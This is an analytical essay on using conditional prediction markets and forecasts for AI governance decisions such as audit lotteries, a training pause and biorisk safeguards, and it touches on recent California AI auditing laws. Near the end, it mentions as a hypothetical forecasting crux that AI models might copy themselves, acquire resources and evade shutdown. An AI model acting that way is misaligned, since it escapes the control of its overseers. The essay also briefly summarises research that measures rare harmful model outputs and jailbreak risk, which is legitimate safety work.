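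### The replies

Hanson agrees that the early price is badly biased, but says nobody should base a decision on it. In this market, that fully answers the objection, because the decision comes after the news. Dynomight therefore made the timing random. Every day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, the organiser closes the markets and settles the bets at once. If it is 2, the organiser reveals the nature of coin B. Otherwise, nothing happens.

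The close and the reveal are now equally likely to come first. Suppose coin B has the higher price until one of them happens. Half the time the markets close before the reveal, and the organiser flips B, which has a 59% chance of landing heads. Otherwise the reveal comes first, and the organiser flips B only if it always lands heads. The chance of flipping B is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 79.5%, and the chance of flipping it and getting heads is 59%. This makes a contract on coin B worth 0.59 / 0.795 ≈ 74 cents, so its price stays above coin A's until the markets close, even though they can close on any day.

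Hanson accepts this too, and suggests splitting the choice into a separate decision at each possible time, between coin A, coin B and waiting. If the decision comes straight after trading in these markets, no news can come between the price and the decision. This works if someone controls the timing and can promise that nothing relevant will emerge in the meantime. A chief executive with an hour set aside for the decision could promise that, but Congress takes weeks to move a bill from committee to a vote and can't stop AI developers from publishing test results while it deliberates.

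Another defence is that the prices are wrong but their order is right, and a decision-maker needs only the order. Suppose nobody will reveal anything about coin B before the market closes. Traders can bid B up to 59.9 cents at no risk, because coin A will still have the higher price and they'll get refunds. But anyone who bids above 60 cents causes the organiser to flip B, and has paid more than 60 cents for something worth 59. So losing options may be overpriced, but nobody has a reason to push a worse option into first place.

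That reasoning holds when the trader's own bid decides the matter, but it fails when news may arrive between the bid and the decision, as in the market with random timing. There, a trick coin with only a 45% chance of heads would be worth 0.45 / 0.725 ≈ 62 cents, still above coin A's 60. If the markets closed before the reveal, the organiser would flip a coin whose chance of heads was 15 percentage points lower than A's. The reasoning is also weaker when traders know different things, because someone who sees B at 61 cents can't tell whether an expert or an enthusiast set that price.

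Manifold's newsletter calls the coin market a contrived case and compares it to gerrymandering in a republic, a real fault that good design can limit. It lists three special features: traders know the exact odds, one option's nature is revealed before the market closes, and the market's own price settles the decision. The exact odds only make the arithmetic simpler. The early reveal is the important feature, and it is common in AI governance, where a safety institute may publish an evaluation or a court may rule at any point before a decision. An untested safeguard that will either work or fail completely is much like coin B.

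*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* makes a stronger claim, that markets in charge of policy would generate misleading prices even without outside news. Its example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square. Traders think a country would approve such a thing only when the economy is strong. They therefore take a high price for approval as a sign that other traders have good news about the economy, which makes approval contracts more attractive and approval more likely. A bailout has the opposite problem, because although it may help, approving it suggests that a crisis is coming. Traders would probably treat an AI pause like a bailout.

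In the post's model, welfare is 0.5 higher in good times than in bad. Suppose, using invented figures, that good and bad times are equally likely, that the market approves the bull with probability 80% in good times and 20% in bad, and that the bull lowers welfare by 0.05. The prices then favor approval by 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) − 0.05 = 0.25.

However, the model assumes that approval follows the state of the economy. The post defends this assumption by arguing that traders gain from a shared belief in it once that belief exists. A trader with private bad news about the economy can bet only on the option that bad times make likely, instead of tying up money in both. This could sustain a shared belief, but it doesn't show that one would form about most policies. The effect also requires traders to have private information about the economy. If there were also an active market on the economy's prospects,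 the approval of a bull would add little to the information already in that market's prices.

*No, Futarchy Doesn't Have an EDT Flaw* rejects the criticism altogether. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the action that would be the best news, rather than the one with the best effects. The post proposes to cancel all bets 99.9% of the time and make the decision at random the rest of the time, and claims that real markets already work a little like this because institutions are erratic. It estimates that when President Trump announced tariffs, share prices moved only about a tenth as far as they would have if traders had expected the tariffs to last. Traders thought he would probably, but not certainly, respond to the fall by backing down.

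The proposal to randomise is sound, but the claim about existing markets depends on the much stronger premise that leaders who ignore the market do so for reasons unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome. A president who ignores a market crash may be in a combative mood that leads to other risky decisions, as in Dynomight's example of a no-fly zone. A little pure noise also isn't enough, since a 5% error rate lowers the early price of coin B only from $1 to 96 cents. In the bronze bull model, deciding 5% of cases by a coin flip without changing the bets reduces the false advantage only from 0.25 to about 0.24.

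### Two other trials

Ford ran internal prediction markets in the mid-2000s, some of them conditional. Employees bet on whether a proposed car feature would reach a set level of customer interest if Ford tested it in market research, so that the company could test only the promising ones. Cowgill and Zitzewitz analysed the results in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, which *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* quotes. Features with high prices did about as well as predicted, but those with low and middling prices did much worse than predicted. No feature whose price fell below its initial value reached the required level of interest.

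The post's writer suspects a selection effect, in which employees thought managers would test an odd idea only if they knew something in its favor. That fits the pattern, but the pattern could also arise if the data count some untested features as failures. Ford told Cowgill and Zitzewitz that some of the features were never shown to customers, and that it may have refunded those bets instead of settling them at zero. Ford also worried about revealing its research results to everyone who traded, and changed the markets partway through so that they no longer depended on the results. An AI developer that let its staff bet on unreleased safety tests would have the same worry.

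Manifold's newsletter also reports a lighter trial, in which the site's users played rock paper scissors against a user called Tumbles. Each round had one market per move, and Manifold played the move with the highest price. Bets on the other two moves were void, and bets on the chosen move paid out if Manifold won the best-of-seven match. Manifold won 4–3, but a player choosing at random would win such a match half the time, so the result doesn't show that the method works. The newsletter's writer doesn't claim much for it.

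### Letting a die decide

Dynomight describes the standard remedy. The decision-maker announces that they will roll a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, everyone gets a refund and the decision-maker does as they please, which may include following the prices. On a 20, the bets stand and the decision-maker chooses by coin flip. Traders win or lose money only when a coin flip picked the option, and the flip doesn't depend on shocks, near misses or private test results. The price for each option is therefore the traders' estimate of P(Y | do(A)).

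A decision market can also keep the bets on its preferred option, as long as every other option has some chance of being chosen and payments on each option are divided by its chance of being chosen. Suppose there are two options and a 2% chance that a coin flip makes the decision. The rejected option then goes ahead 1% of the time, so payments on it are multiplied by 1/0.01, or 100. The preferred option goes ahead 99% of the time, so payments on it are multiplied by 1/0.99, an increase of about 1%.

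These weights correct the price of coin B. After the reveal, the market prefers B if it always lands heads and coin A otherwise. For someone who bought a coin B contract at price p:

| | B always lands heads | B always lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 59% | 41% |
| Chance that the organiser flips B | 99% | 1% |
| Payment multiplied by | 1.01 | 100 |
| Result if the organiser flips B | gain of 1.01 × (1 − p) | loss of 100 × p |
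| Average result | gain of 1 − p | loss of p |

The buyer's expected profit is 0.59 × (1 − p) − 0.41 × p = 0.59 − p, so the contract is worth 59 cents. Coin B is no longer a free bet, because the refund is gone and a buyer who turns out to be wrong now faces a small chance of a very large loss.

Randomisation also discourages lying. Suppose an agency will adopt whichever of two safeguards has the better forecast, and pays an adviser for improving the log score of the forecast for the one it adopts. The current forecasts are a 50% chance that a filter works and a 90% chance that a monitor works. The adviser agrees about the monitor but knows that the filter's true chance is 80%. An honest report earns nothing, because the agency adopts the monitor, whose forecast the adviser has not changed. If the adviser instead reports 80% for the filter but lowers the monitor's forecast to 70%, the agency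 adopts the filter, which is the worse safeguard. The false forecast is never scored, and the adviser expects to gain 0.19 points. If the agency instead chooses at random, with some chance of adopting each safeguard, and divides the payment by the chance of the one it adopts, an honest report earns the same expected 0.19 points, and lying about the monitor reduces that by 0.12.

Commenters on *No, Futarchy Doesn't Have an EDT Flaw* cite academic work by Chen and colleagues that likewise requires some randomness, so that every option gets explored. They also discuss who would pay for the scaled-up bets. If the bets stand only 0.1% of the time, a $10,000 subsidy for traders must grow to $10 million to be worth the same to them. The post's writer thinks an insurer would provide this for about $10,010, since its expected payout is $10,000. A commenter objects that holding money in reserve has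 a cost even if it is never paid out. This objection is serious for a single market, because reserving $10 million for a year at 5% interest costs $500,000. Another commenter suggests running 1,000 markets at once and letting exactly one, chosen at random, stand, so that the same $10 million could back them all.

Manipulation is a further worry. In an example from *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, a company called Pork, Inc. wants a government contract. The bets stand only 1% of the time, and officials otherwise award the contract to the company with the higher price about 80% of the time. By buying its own market contracts to keep the price up, Pork wins the award 79.2% of the time but risks its money only 0.5% of the time, so it could afford to commit about 158 times the value of the award. These figures are for stakes of ordinary size. If payments grow in line with the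 odds, Pork's expected losses are the same as in an ordinary market, and other traders have the usual reason to bet against it, if they can find the capital.

The post also claims that the prices become ordinary conditional forecasts again once officials act on them. The example doesn't support this. Pork distorts the price because it wants the award, but a trader who just wants to win the bet still cares only about cases where the coin decides.

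### Skipping some of the policies that pass

Randomly adopting a bad policy is usually worse than randomly rejecting a good one. *Decision Selection Bias* therefore suggests that a system run by decision markets should randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise adopt. Hanson says these rejections should give good estimates of what happens when a policy is not adopted, but that estimates of what happens when it is adopted could still be biased.

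A commenter asked whether the bets would also have to be conditional on the rejection being random. They would, because an ordinary price conditional on rejection mostly reflects proposals rejected on their merits. If the system would otherwise adopt half of all proposals, it rejects 50% on their merits and another 2.5% at random, so fewer than 5% of rejections are random.

The scheme is more useful than Hanson's description suggests if it has a separate contract for random rejections. Traders can then bet on P(Y₀ = 1 | A), the quantity missing from the split of the gap, because a random rejection blocks a policy that was about to be adopted. Comparing outcomes after random rejections with outcomes where the adoption went through gives the effect where adopted.

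For the pause on frontier training, that would mean using a lottery to strike down a law that Congress had passed. In the simple model of the pause, this would happen with probability 1.5% × 5% = 0.075%, so payments would have to be about 1,300 times as large. Striking down the law would also raise the risk of a billion-dollar disaster from 62% to 77%. No legislature would agree to this after a shock, and traders who doubted that the lottery would be obeyed would go back to ordinary conditional prices.

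### Which AI decisions could use a lottery

A lottery suits frequent, reversible decisions that each have modest stakes. Choosing whom to audit is the best example in AI governance. Suppose an agency oversees 40 developers and has the staff to audit 10 a year. If it draws the 10 by lot, each developer has a 25% chance of an audit, so payments on bets about audited developers need to be only four times as large as they would be if the audit were certain. Traders could forecast each developer's chance of a serious security breach with and without an audit, and the agency could use the prices to decide where to send extra staff.

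The agency would rather audit the riskiest developers, and it can still favor them when it selects by chance. The odds of an audit don't have to be equal, as long as they are known and every developer has some chance of being audited and some chance of not being audited. The agency could give risky developers a 50% chance and the others 10%, then multiply payments for forecasts about audited developers by 2 for the risky group and by 10 for the others.

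Such a lottery is also an experiment, and its results will eventually show how good the forecasts were, though this may take years. If audits halved the yearly chance of a breach from 20% to 10%, we would expect one breach in a year among the 10 audited developers and six among the other 30, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The prices are useful until there is enough data to judge whether audits work.

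A regulator can also randomize when a duty takes effect. If a law will eventually require every developer to report incidents, the regulator can draw lots to decide who starts in January and who starts a year later. This lottery is easier to defend because no developer escapes the duty. But it can only reveal effects that appear within a year, so it would provide little evidence about how the duty affects the risk of a rare catastrophe.

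The same logic applies to choosing research on safeguards. Dynomight suggests collecting a hundred proposals for expensive trials, opening a market on the result of each, funding a random 5% and refunding the bets on the rest. The funder can then use the market prices to choose another 10% to run. A public AI safety institute could do this with proposals to test monitoring tools or training for users, and would get forecasts for all hundred trials while paying to run fifteen.

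At the other extreme, a treaty would be very hard to decide at random. It needs the consent of several governments, none of which would leave to chance whether it was bound, and the decision is made only once. A national pause has similar problems. A developer could in principle decide at random whether to release a model's weights, but it can't take them back, so even a 1% chance of releasing dangerous ones may be too high.

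People can't randomise choices that others make. As a commenter points out under *No, Futarchy Doesn't Have an EDT Flaw*, someone who fears a lawsuit from Apple might want to know Apple's chance of winning if it sues, but can't make Apple choose at random. American officials can't randomise what China does, either. Another commenter notes that when success is uncertain, only the attempt can be randomised. A senator could flip a coin to decide whether to introduce a bill, and a market could estimate the effect of introducing it. Multiplying or dividing that effect by the chance of passage wouldn't give the effect of the law, since a bill may be most likely to pass in the circumstances where it would make the most difference.

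### Close votes and vetoes

Some decisions are almost random even though nobody planned them that way. Dynomight reports Hanson's suggestion of a market on what each presidential candidate would do in office, with bets that stand only if the vote is nearly tied. When a few thousand ballots out of many millions settle an election, weather and traffic could have changed the winner, so the winner's identity reveals little about the country. Dynomight adds that a close result can itself affect what happens next. If one candidate would dispute a narrow defeat and cause riots, the market will make a narrow win for the other look dangerous, even though that other candidate might be the safer choice after a clear result.

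Prices during a close vote count provide similar information. Suppose (with invented figures) that a candidate's chance of winning rises from 40% to 90% in one evening, while a share index rises by 1%. If news of the count alone caused both changes, traders think the index is worth 1% / 0.5 = 2% more under that candidate. The same calculation could mislead over several weeks of campaigning, because an economic recovery could have helped both the candidate and the index.

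A close vote in Congress on an AI bill is much less random than it looks. Party leaders count votes beforehand and seldom bring up a bill they expect to lose. They may have planned a 51–49 victory, but a 49–51 defeat means something surprised them, perhaps a news story that morning, which may itself affect the risk. Members can also trade their votes for promises about other bills, so a narrow win can bring other policies with it.

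Even if chance decided a close vote, for instance because a senator's flight was late, the result would identify the bill's effect only in the circumstances that produce close votes. A pause might pass easily after a frightening shock, and would never come to a vote in calm times. Close votes therefore couldn't replace the estimates for shocks and for quiet years.

A governor's veto can surprise traders even though it depends on one person's judgement and isn't random. Suppose a market gives even odds on whether the governor will sign an AI safety bill, and another market puts the chance of a serious accident at 5.0%. The governor vetoes the bill, and the second price rises to 5.4%. Since 5.0% was the average of the risks with and without a signature, traders must have put the risk at 4.6% if the governor signed. The gap is 0.8 points, which equals the 0.4-point jump divided by the 50% chance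 traders had given to a signature. If traders had been 90% sure of a veto, the same gap would have moved the price by only 0.08 points, too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

Those 0.8 points combine the effect traders expected the bill to have with what they learned about the governor. If traders infer from the veto that the governor will also oppose every later AI bill, some of the increase reflects the expected loss of those bills. If they infer that state officials have privately concluded that the danger is small, the increase understates the effect they expected from this bill. Using the share prices of AI companies instead would create a different problem, because those prices would mostly reflect the cost of complying with the law.

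## What rare policies and rare outcomes leave undetermined

Assigning audits by lottery could reveal their effects, but no legislature will decide on a national pause on AI training that way. Analysts have only forecasts for such decisions. If a policy is unlikely, as a pause is, a forecast conditional on it covers only a small share of the situations in which a decision-maker might impose it. This is the main limit on forecasts about a pause. Forecasts about screening DNA orders have a different limit, because screening could well become law but the epidemics it is meant to prevent are rare. When an outcome is that unlikely, decades can pass before anyone learns whether a forecast of it was any good.

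### What three numbers leave open

Take Opus 5's forecasts for the pause at face value: a 1.5% chance that it passes, with a 62% risk of a billion-dollar disaster if it does and 8% if it doesn't. The risk if a decision ruled out the pause is an average over the worlds where Congress would have rejected it anyway and the worlds where Congress would have passed it:

P(Y | do(not A)) = P(Y | not A) × P(not A) + P(Y₀ = 1 | A) × P(A).

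The first product is 8% × 98.5% = 7.88%. The forecasts don't determine P(Y₀ = 1 | A), the risk without a pause in the worlds that would in fact have one, so it could be between 0 and 100%. Those worlds have a total probability of 1.5%, so they add between 0 and 1.5 percentage points. The overall risk without a pause therefore lies between 7.9% and 9.4%.

Congress passes a pause in 1.5% of worlds, and 62% of those end in disaster, so they contribute 62% × 1.5% = 0.93% to the risk under an imposed pause. Anywhere from none to all of the other 98.5% of worlds could end in disaster under a pause, so that risk is between 0.93% and 99.43%. The risk without a pause is between 7.88% and 9.38%, so the effect of the pause is between 0.93 − 9.38 ≈ −8 and 99.43 − 7.88 ≈ +92 percentage points.

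The economist Charles Manski derived bounds of this kind in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1990). They require no assumptions about how the policy was chosen or about hidden common causes (*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals*, 2025). The range is always 100 points wide, however common the policy is. Before any forecasts, the effect could be anywhere between −100 and +100 points, so the three numbers halve the range. But a range of that width always includes zero, and *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of the field, concludes that data alone can't determine even the sign of an effect.

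Rarity changes which risk remains uncertain. Opus 5's forecasts determine the risk without a pause to within 1.5 points, so they are a decent guide to the status quo for anyone who trusts the forecaster. But they barely constrain the risk under an imposed pause. The bounds show how much of any estimate must come from beliefs about what a pause would do rather than from the pair of conditional forecasts.

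### What each assumption adds

According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran used worst-case bounds in 1953 for surveys with missing answers but gave them up because they were often too wide to be useful. Researchers usually narrow such bounds by adding assumptions, and the choice of assumption can matter more than the data.

*Manski Bounds* (Tabarrok, 2008) describes Manski and Nagin's analysis of records of 13,197 young offenders in Utah in the early 1970s. Judges had sent 11% of them to residential treatment, and 77% of that group reoffended within two years, compared with 59% of the rest. With no assumptions, the effect of residential treatment on reoffending could have been anywhere between −56 and +44 percentage points.

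Manski and Nagin then tried two theories of how judges decide. If judges pick whichever sentence makes reoffending less likely, residential treatment could reduce reoffending by at most 2 to 4 points, depending on the offender's record, and might increase it by far more. If judges send the worst offenders to residential treatment regardless of whether it works, it could reduce reoffending by 48 points or more, and could increase it by at most 9. Tabarrok concludes that the answer depends much more on what one assumes about judges than on the data.

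We can make similar assumptions about Congress and the pause:

| Assumption | Effect of a pause on the risk, in points |
|---|---|
| None | −8 to +92 |
| Congress always makes the safer choice | −0.6 to +91 |
| Worlds with a pause are at least as dangerous as the others, whether or not a pause is in place | −8 to +54 |
| A pause never causes a disaster | −8 to 0 |

If Congress always makes the safer choice, a pause can help only in the 1.5% of worlds where it passes. The risk there is 62% with the pause and can't exceed 100% without it, so the average benefit is at most 1.5% × 38 ≈ 0.6 percentage points. The assumption about Congress is hard to believe, because it could reject a pause for many reasons unrelated to safety.

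The assumption about dangerous worlds fits Opus 5's account of a shock. It makes the 54-point gap between the two forecasts an upper limit on the harm a pause could do, but doesn't determine whether a pause would help or harm. Only the last assumption determines that, because it assumes that a pause does no harm. Someone who thinks a pause would let less careful developers catch up should reject that assumption.

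*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* recommends reporting how much each assumption shrinks the bounds. This seems like a good habit for policy advice too, because a legislator who doubts one assumption can then see how wide the bounds are without it.

### A tenth of a percentage point

Small errors also matter more when a policy is rare. A forecaster can get the 62% probability of a disaster given a pause by dividing the probability of both, 0.93%, by the probability of a pause, 1.5%. If the 0.93% is off by 0.1 points, the result moves by 0.1/1.5 ≈ 6.7 points, to about 55% or 69%. The same error in the probability of a disaster and no pause would move the 8% forecast for a disaster given no pause by only about 0.1 points.

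Hardly anyone can tell a 0.93% chance from a 1.03% chance, and markets would struggle too. If a site quotes prices in whole cents, a contract on the pause trades at 1 or 2 cents and a contract on both the pause and a disaster trades at 1 cent. Dividing the second price by the first gives a conditional forecast of either 100% or 50%.

Forecasters can avoid the division by imagining a world with a pause and judging the risk directly, as Opus 5 seems to have done. But they should check that the implied joint probability makes sense to them. If they think the chance of both a pause and a disaster is about 0.5%, they should lower either the 62% or the 1.5%.

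### How little the record can teach

With a rare outcome, evidence builds up too slowly to be of use, even if the policy is common. Suppose the biorisk survey's two figures, 1.25% a year with the new AI capability and 0.4% once safeguards are added, are exactly right for imposed policies, and a historian wants to confirm the difference from the record. By the usual standard, the historian accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't there and wants an 80% chance of finding one that is. The number of independent years needed with safeguards, and again without them, is

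n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

With p₁ = 0.0125 and p₂ = 0.004, n is roughly 1,770. The historian would expect about 22 epidemics in the years without safeguards and 7 in the years with them. Because the survey question covers the whole world, each calendar year provides one observation.

Less demanding standards of evidence don't help much. An official might think it equally likely that safeguards cut the annual risk of an epidemic to 0.4% and that they leave it at 1.25%. After ten years with safeguards and no epidemic, the official should put the chance that they work at 52%. If an epidemic strikes in the first year, that chance should fall to 24%. In practice, a single epidemic would probably discredit the safeguards completely, even though working safeguards would still allow one every 250 years on average.

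Scoring rules face the same shortage of evidence. Suppose the true risk is 0.4% and a forecaster says 0.3%. The expected loss in log score is

0.004 × ln(0.004/0.003) + 0.996 × ln(0.996/0.997) ≈ 0.00015

nats, the unit for scores that use natural logarithms. Showing that an accurate rival is better, by the historian's standard, would take more than 100,000 independent questions of this kind. If the question is also conditional on a policy with a 1.5% chance, so that it is usually annulled, the expected loss falls to about 0.000002 nats. No forecaster will spend an afternoon on research for that.

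Scoring rules differ somewhat in how heavily they penalise larger errors. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the log score over the Brier score, which penalises the squared error. If the truth is 0.4% and a forecaster says 0.04%, the log score penalises this tenfold error about as much as calling a fair coin 55% likely to land heads. Under the Brier score, the penalty for the tenfold error is nearly 200 times smaller than for the coin. The log score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, whereas a forecaster can recover from that mistake under the Brier score.

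Better rules can't supply the missing events, and people tend to make the problem worse by checking forecasts only after a disaster. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) discusses this as the "forecaster's dilemma". If forecasts get attention only when something extreme happens, someone who always predicts calamity looks more accurate than a skilled forecaster. In the biorisk example, someone who said 5% every year would be far too pessimistic, but in the year of an epidemic they would outscore a forecaster who correctly said 0.4%.

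A superforecaster's record is some reason to trust their judgement of a 0.4% risk, but few of the questions in that record could have tested such a judgement. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain that the superforecasting program was meant to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgements, which required questions that resolved quickly.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose a substitute for missing outcomes, which they call reciprocal scoring. Organisers randomly assign strong forecasters to separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. Everyone gets feedback within days, even on a question about 2050 or about a policy that nobody will adopt. Both teams could share a mistake, and Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge that this danger is most serious for estimates of what a policy would do, because those estimates can never be checked against an outcome.

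### How people judge very small probabilities

The economist Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute told 80,000 Hours that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" (*What superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). He was discussing the institute's tournament on existential risk, in which experts gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and superforecasters gave 1%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group persuaded the other much, although they had four months to discuss their reasons and incentives to share their best arguments.

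The general public's risk estimates can depend more on the format of the question than on the risk itself. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, it gave respondents examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of death by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

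The follow-up changed two things, so the fall could come from the examples or from the switch to odds. One of the examples was the chance that a newborn will become US president, which the institute put at 1 in 10 million. The median answer was close to that, so many respondents may have given extinction about the same odds as the least likely example on the list. But the original 5% is no more trustworthy, because a percentage scale makes 1% look like the natural choice for "very unlikely".

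*Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes two online surveys, each of more than 200 people, that asked about extinction in the same words but got median estimates of 1% and 0.00001%. In another study, the lowest option was 1%, labelled "No chance, almost no chance", so anyone who thought the risk was one in a million had to give an answer 10,000 times too high.

Experts and superforecasters are probably steadier, since they are used to thinking in probabilities and many already had views on the subject, but they aren't immune to error. People generally overestimate rare events and avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, and this can carry over to averages of many people's forecasts, as *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* explains. One reason is that a person who believes 0.1% can err upwards by many percentage points but downwards by at most 0.1. If nine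 people say 0.1% and one carelessly says 5%, the mean is 0.59%, almost six times what most of them believe. The median avoids this problem, but it doesn't correct a bias that most respondents share.

The research organisation Rethink Priorities found a similar bias on two forecasting sites, Metaculus and PredictionBook. Users overestimated the chance that a question would resolve positively, and the overestimate seemed to be larger when the resolution date was further away. That is worrying for forecasts about AI policy, which often concern events that are years away and would change the status quo.

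Comparison with known risks can still help if researchers choose the comparisons carefully. Coin tosses are a convenient scale because nobody disputes the odds. The probability of eight heads in a row is 0.39% and of six in a row is 1.6%, so experts could say whether an epidemic next year is more or less likely than each. To measure how much the scale influences the answers, researchers could give some respondents comparisons mostly above the expected answer and others comparisons mostly below it. If the median moves tenfold between the versions, a threefold difference between forecasts with and without safeguards doesn't mean much unless the same people gave both forecasts on the same scale.

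### Ratios and steps

People disagree so much about the level of a rare risk that it can be better to ask by what factor a policy would change it. Suppose two respondents to Parry and colleagues' survey put the annual risk at 0.005% and 1%, but agree that screening would halve it. The reductions they expect are 0.0025 and 0.5 percentage points, which look like a deep disagreement about screening even though the ratios are identical.

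But the official who has to pay for screening needs to know the absolute reduction in risk. If each epidemic kills 100,000 people, halving the risk saves 2.5 expected lives a year on one respondent's view and 500 on the other's. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the absolute reduction for this reason, and recommend dividing it by the policy's cost when officials are comparing several policies. Researchers can get both the ratio and the absolute reduction by asking each respondent for the risk without the policy and for the ratio, then multiplying. The ratio question still has to treat the policy as imposed, or the answers will include the selection term.

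Misjudging small probabilities affects the difference and the ratio differently. If a respondent doubles every small probability, the difference doubles but the ratio stays the same. If a respondent instead adds 0.3 percentage points to every probability, 1.25% and 0.4% become 1.55% and 0.7%, so the difference stays the same but the ratio falls from 3.1 to 2.2. The studies of overestimation don't show which error is more common in expert forecasts, so both measures are worth reporting.

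Another way to avoid tiny numbers is to break the path to harm into steps. As an invented example, suppose that in a given year there is a 20% chance that someone seriously plans a biological attack, a 50% chance that they then obtain what they need, a 62.5% chance that they then make the pathogen, and a 20% chance that its release causes an epidemic. Multiplying these gives a 1.25% chance of such an epidemic. If safeguards cut the chance of making the pathogen to 20%, that falls to 0.4%. Respondents never have to name a probability below 20%, and they can see where the safeguards act.

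Errors multiply, so someone who overestimates each of the four steps by a quarter will overestimate the total risk by a factor of 2.4. The ratio is more robust because the steps that the safeguards don't affect cancel out.

That cancellation holds only if the policy leaves the probabilities of the later steps unchanged, and it may not. If safeguards stop mostly clumsy attackers, those who still succeed in making a pathogen will be more skilled, and might have a 30% chance of causing an epidemic instead of 20%. The risk with safeguards would then be 0.6%, and reusing the old 20% would overstate how much the safeguards reduce risk. The probability of each step therefore has to be forecast given the policy and all the earlier steps.

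Listing alternative routes to the same harm can also raise the total probability people give it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warn that people often give an event a lower probability than the sum of the probabilities they give its parts, for example a war anywhere compared with wars in each region. A survey that listed ten ways for AI to cause an epidemic would probably get a higher total than one that asked about such an epidemic in a single question. Showing respondents both totals and asking them to reconcile them at least exposes the problem.

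Some steps between a policy and a rare outcome can be measured instead of guessed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely a model is to produce a particular harmful output at least once in use, from tests with only 100 or 1,000 queries. It measures the probability of the output for each test query, then extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities to the much larger number of queries users will send. The overall risk can be high even if no single query is likely to produce the output. For example, a one-in-a-million chance per query becomes a 63% chance over a million queries. The extrapolation assumes that the highest probabilities follow a power law, which many but not all of them did. A company could use this method to measure how protection against jailbreaks changes the risk of a harmful output, but it would still need to forecast what an attacker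 would do with that output.

### Commoner outcomes as proxies

Instead of waiting for epidemics, researchers can study something that happens more often and leads to them. Suppose (again with invented figures) that serious attempts at biological attack occur in 20% of years without a screening law and 8% of years with one. The risk of a large epidemic is 5% in a year with an attempt and 0.25% in any other year. Then the law reduces the risk by

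(5% − 0.25%) × (20% − 8%) ≈ 0.57 percentage points,

from 1.2% to 0.63%. Detecting the change in epidemics directly would take about 4,400 years under each policy, but detecting the change in attempts would take about 127. That is still far too long for one country's law, though it would be manageable for a proxy that can be counted every month or in each of many laboratories. Aldred's workshop, the wet-lab trial and many AI safety tests all rely on proxies in some form.

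The calculation is correct if the law affects epidemics only through attempts, and if no unaccounted-for factor changes both the chance of an attempt and the chance of an epidemic. Under these conditions, an attempt is equally dangerous with or without the law. But if the law stops only amateurs who would never have succeeded, the risk of an epidemic in a year with an attempt might rise from 5% to about 12%. Attempts would then fall by more than half while the overall risk of an epidemic stayed at 1.2%.

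A proxy can be just as misleading when it shares a cause with the outcome. In the earlier example, a rule prevents small incidents but not disasters. Without the rule, the risk of disaster is 14% after an incident and 6.5% otherwise. The rule cuts the chance of an incident from 60% to 22.5%, so using incidents as a proxy gives an apparent benefit of 7.5% × 37.5% ≈ 2.8 points, although the true effect on disaster risk is zero. Incidents predict disasters in this example because both are more common in a hazardous world, and preventing incidents doesn't make the world less hazardous.

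Several proxies together may capture more of a policy's effect than any one of them. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock point to Susan Athey and colleagues, who combined short-run measures into an index to estimate how childhood programs affect people's lives as adults. Economists can check such an index against data on people who have already grown up, but there is no set of past AI catastrophes for checking an index of AI proxies.

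Informative events also tend to be unlikely. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock observe that a clash in the South China Sea that kills a few people is fairly likely but barely changes the long-run risk to humanity. Karger told 80,000 Hours about a project with 22 people who disagreed about the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put it at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. Answering the best question that would resolve by 2030 was expected to close only about one percentage point of that gap. The sceptics would have become ten times more worried if an independent evaluator had found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown, but they gave this about a 1% chance.

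## When policies, countries and forecasters move together

AI policies often arrive several at a time. Over three weeks in September 2026, California enacted two laws on AI auditing, the United States and China agreed to hold talks about AI, and six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. An August forecast of what would happen if one of these measures went ahead would partly have been a forecast of the others' effects. One government's rule can also change the risks that other countries face. Forecasters read the same news and make some of the same mistakes.

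### What came with the auditing laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the two California laws on September 9. AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register with the state from 2029, and SB 813 creates a voluntary state credential for auditors who can show expertise in assessing AI risks (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). Neither law requires developers to have an audit. The credential supplements registration, and the sponsors had amended the bills to work together, announcing that "both bills need to be enacted to go into effect" (EIN Presswire, *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*). It was therefore very unlikely that only one would take effect, so a forecast conditional on SB 813 was in practice also conditional on AB 1405.

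On September 18, Newsom issued an order that brought some of the laws' deadlines forward by about a year and set up a panel of experts. In November the panel recommended mandatory independent testing, state authority to shut down dangerous AI systems in an emergency, and limits on using AI to design AI (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Newsom then drafted bills and asked legislators to pass them within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*).

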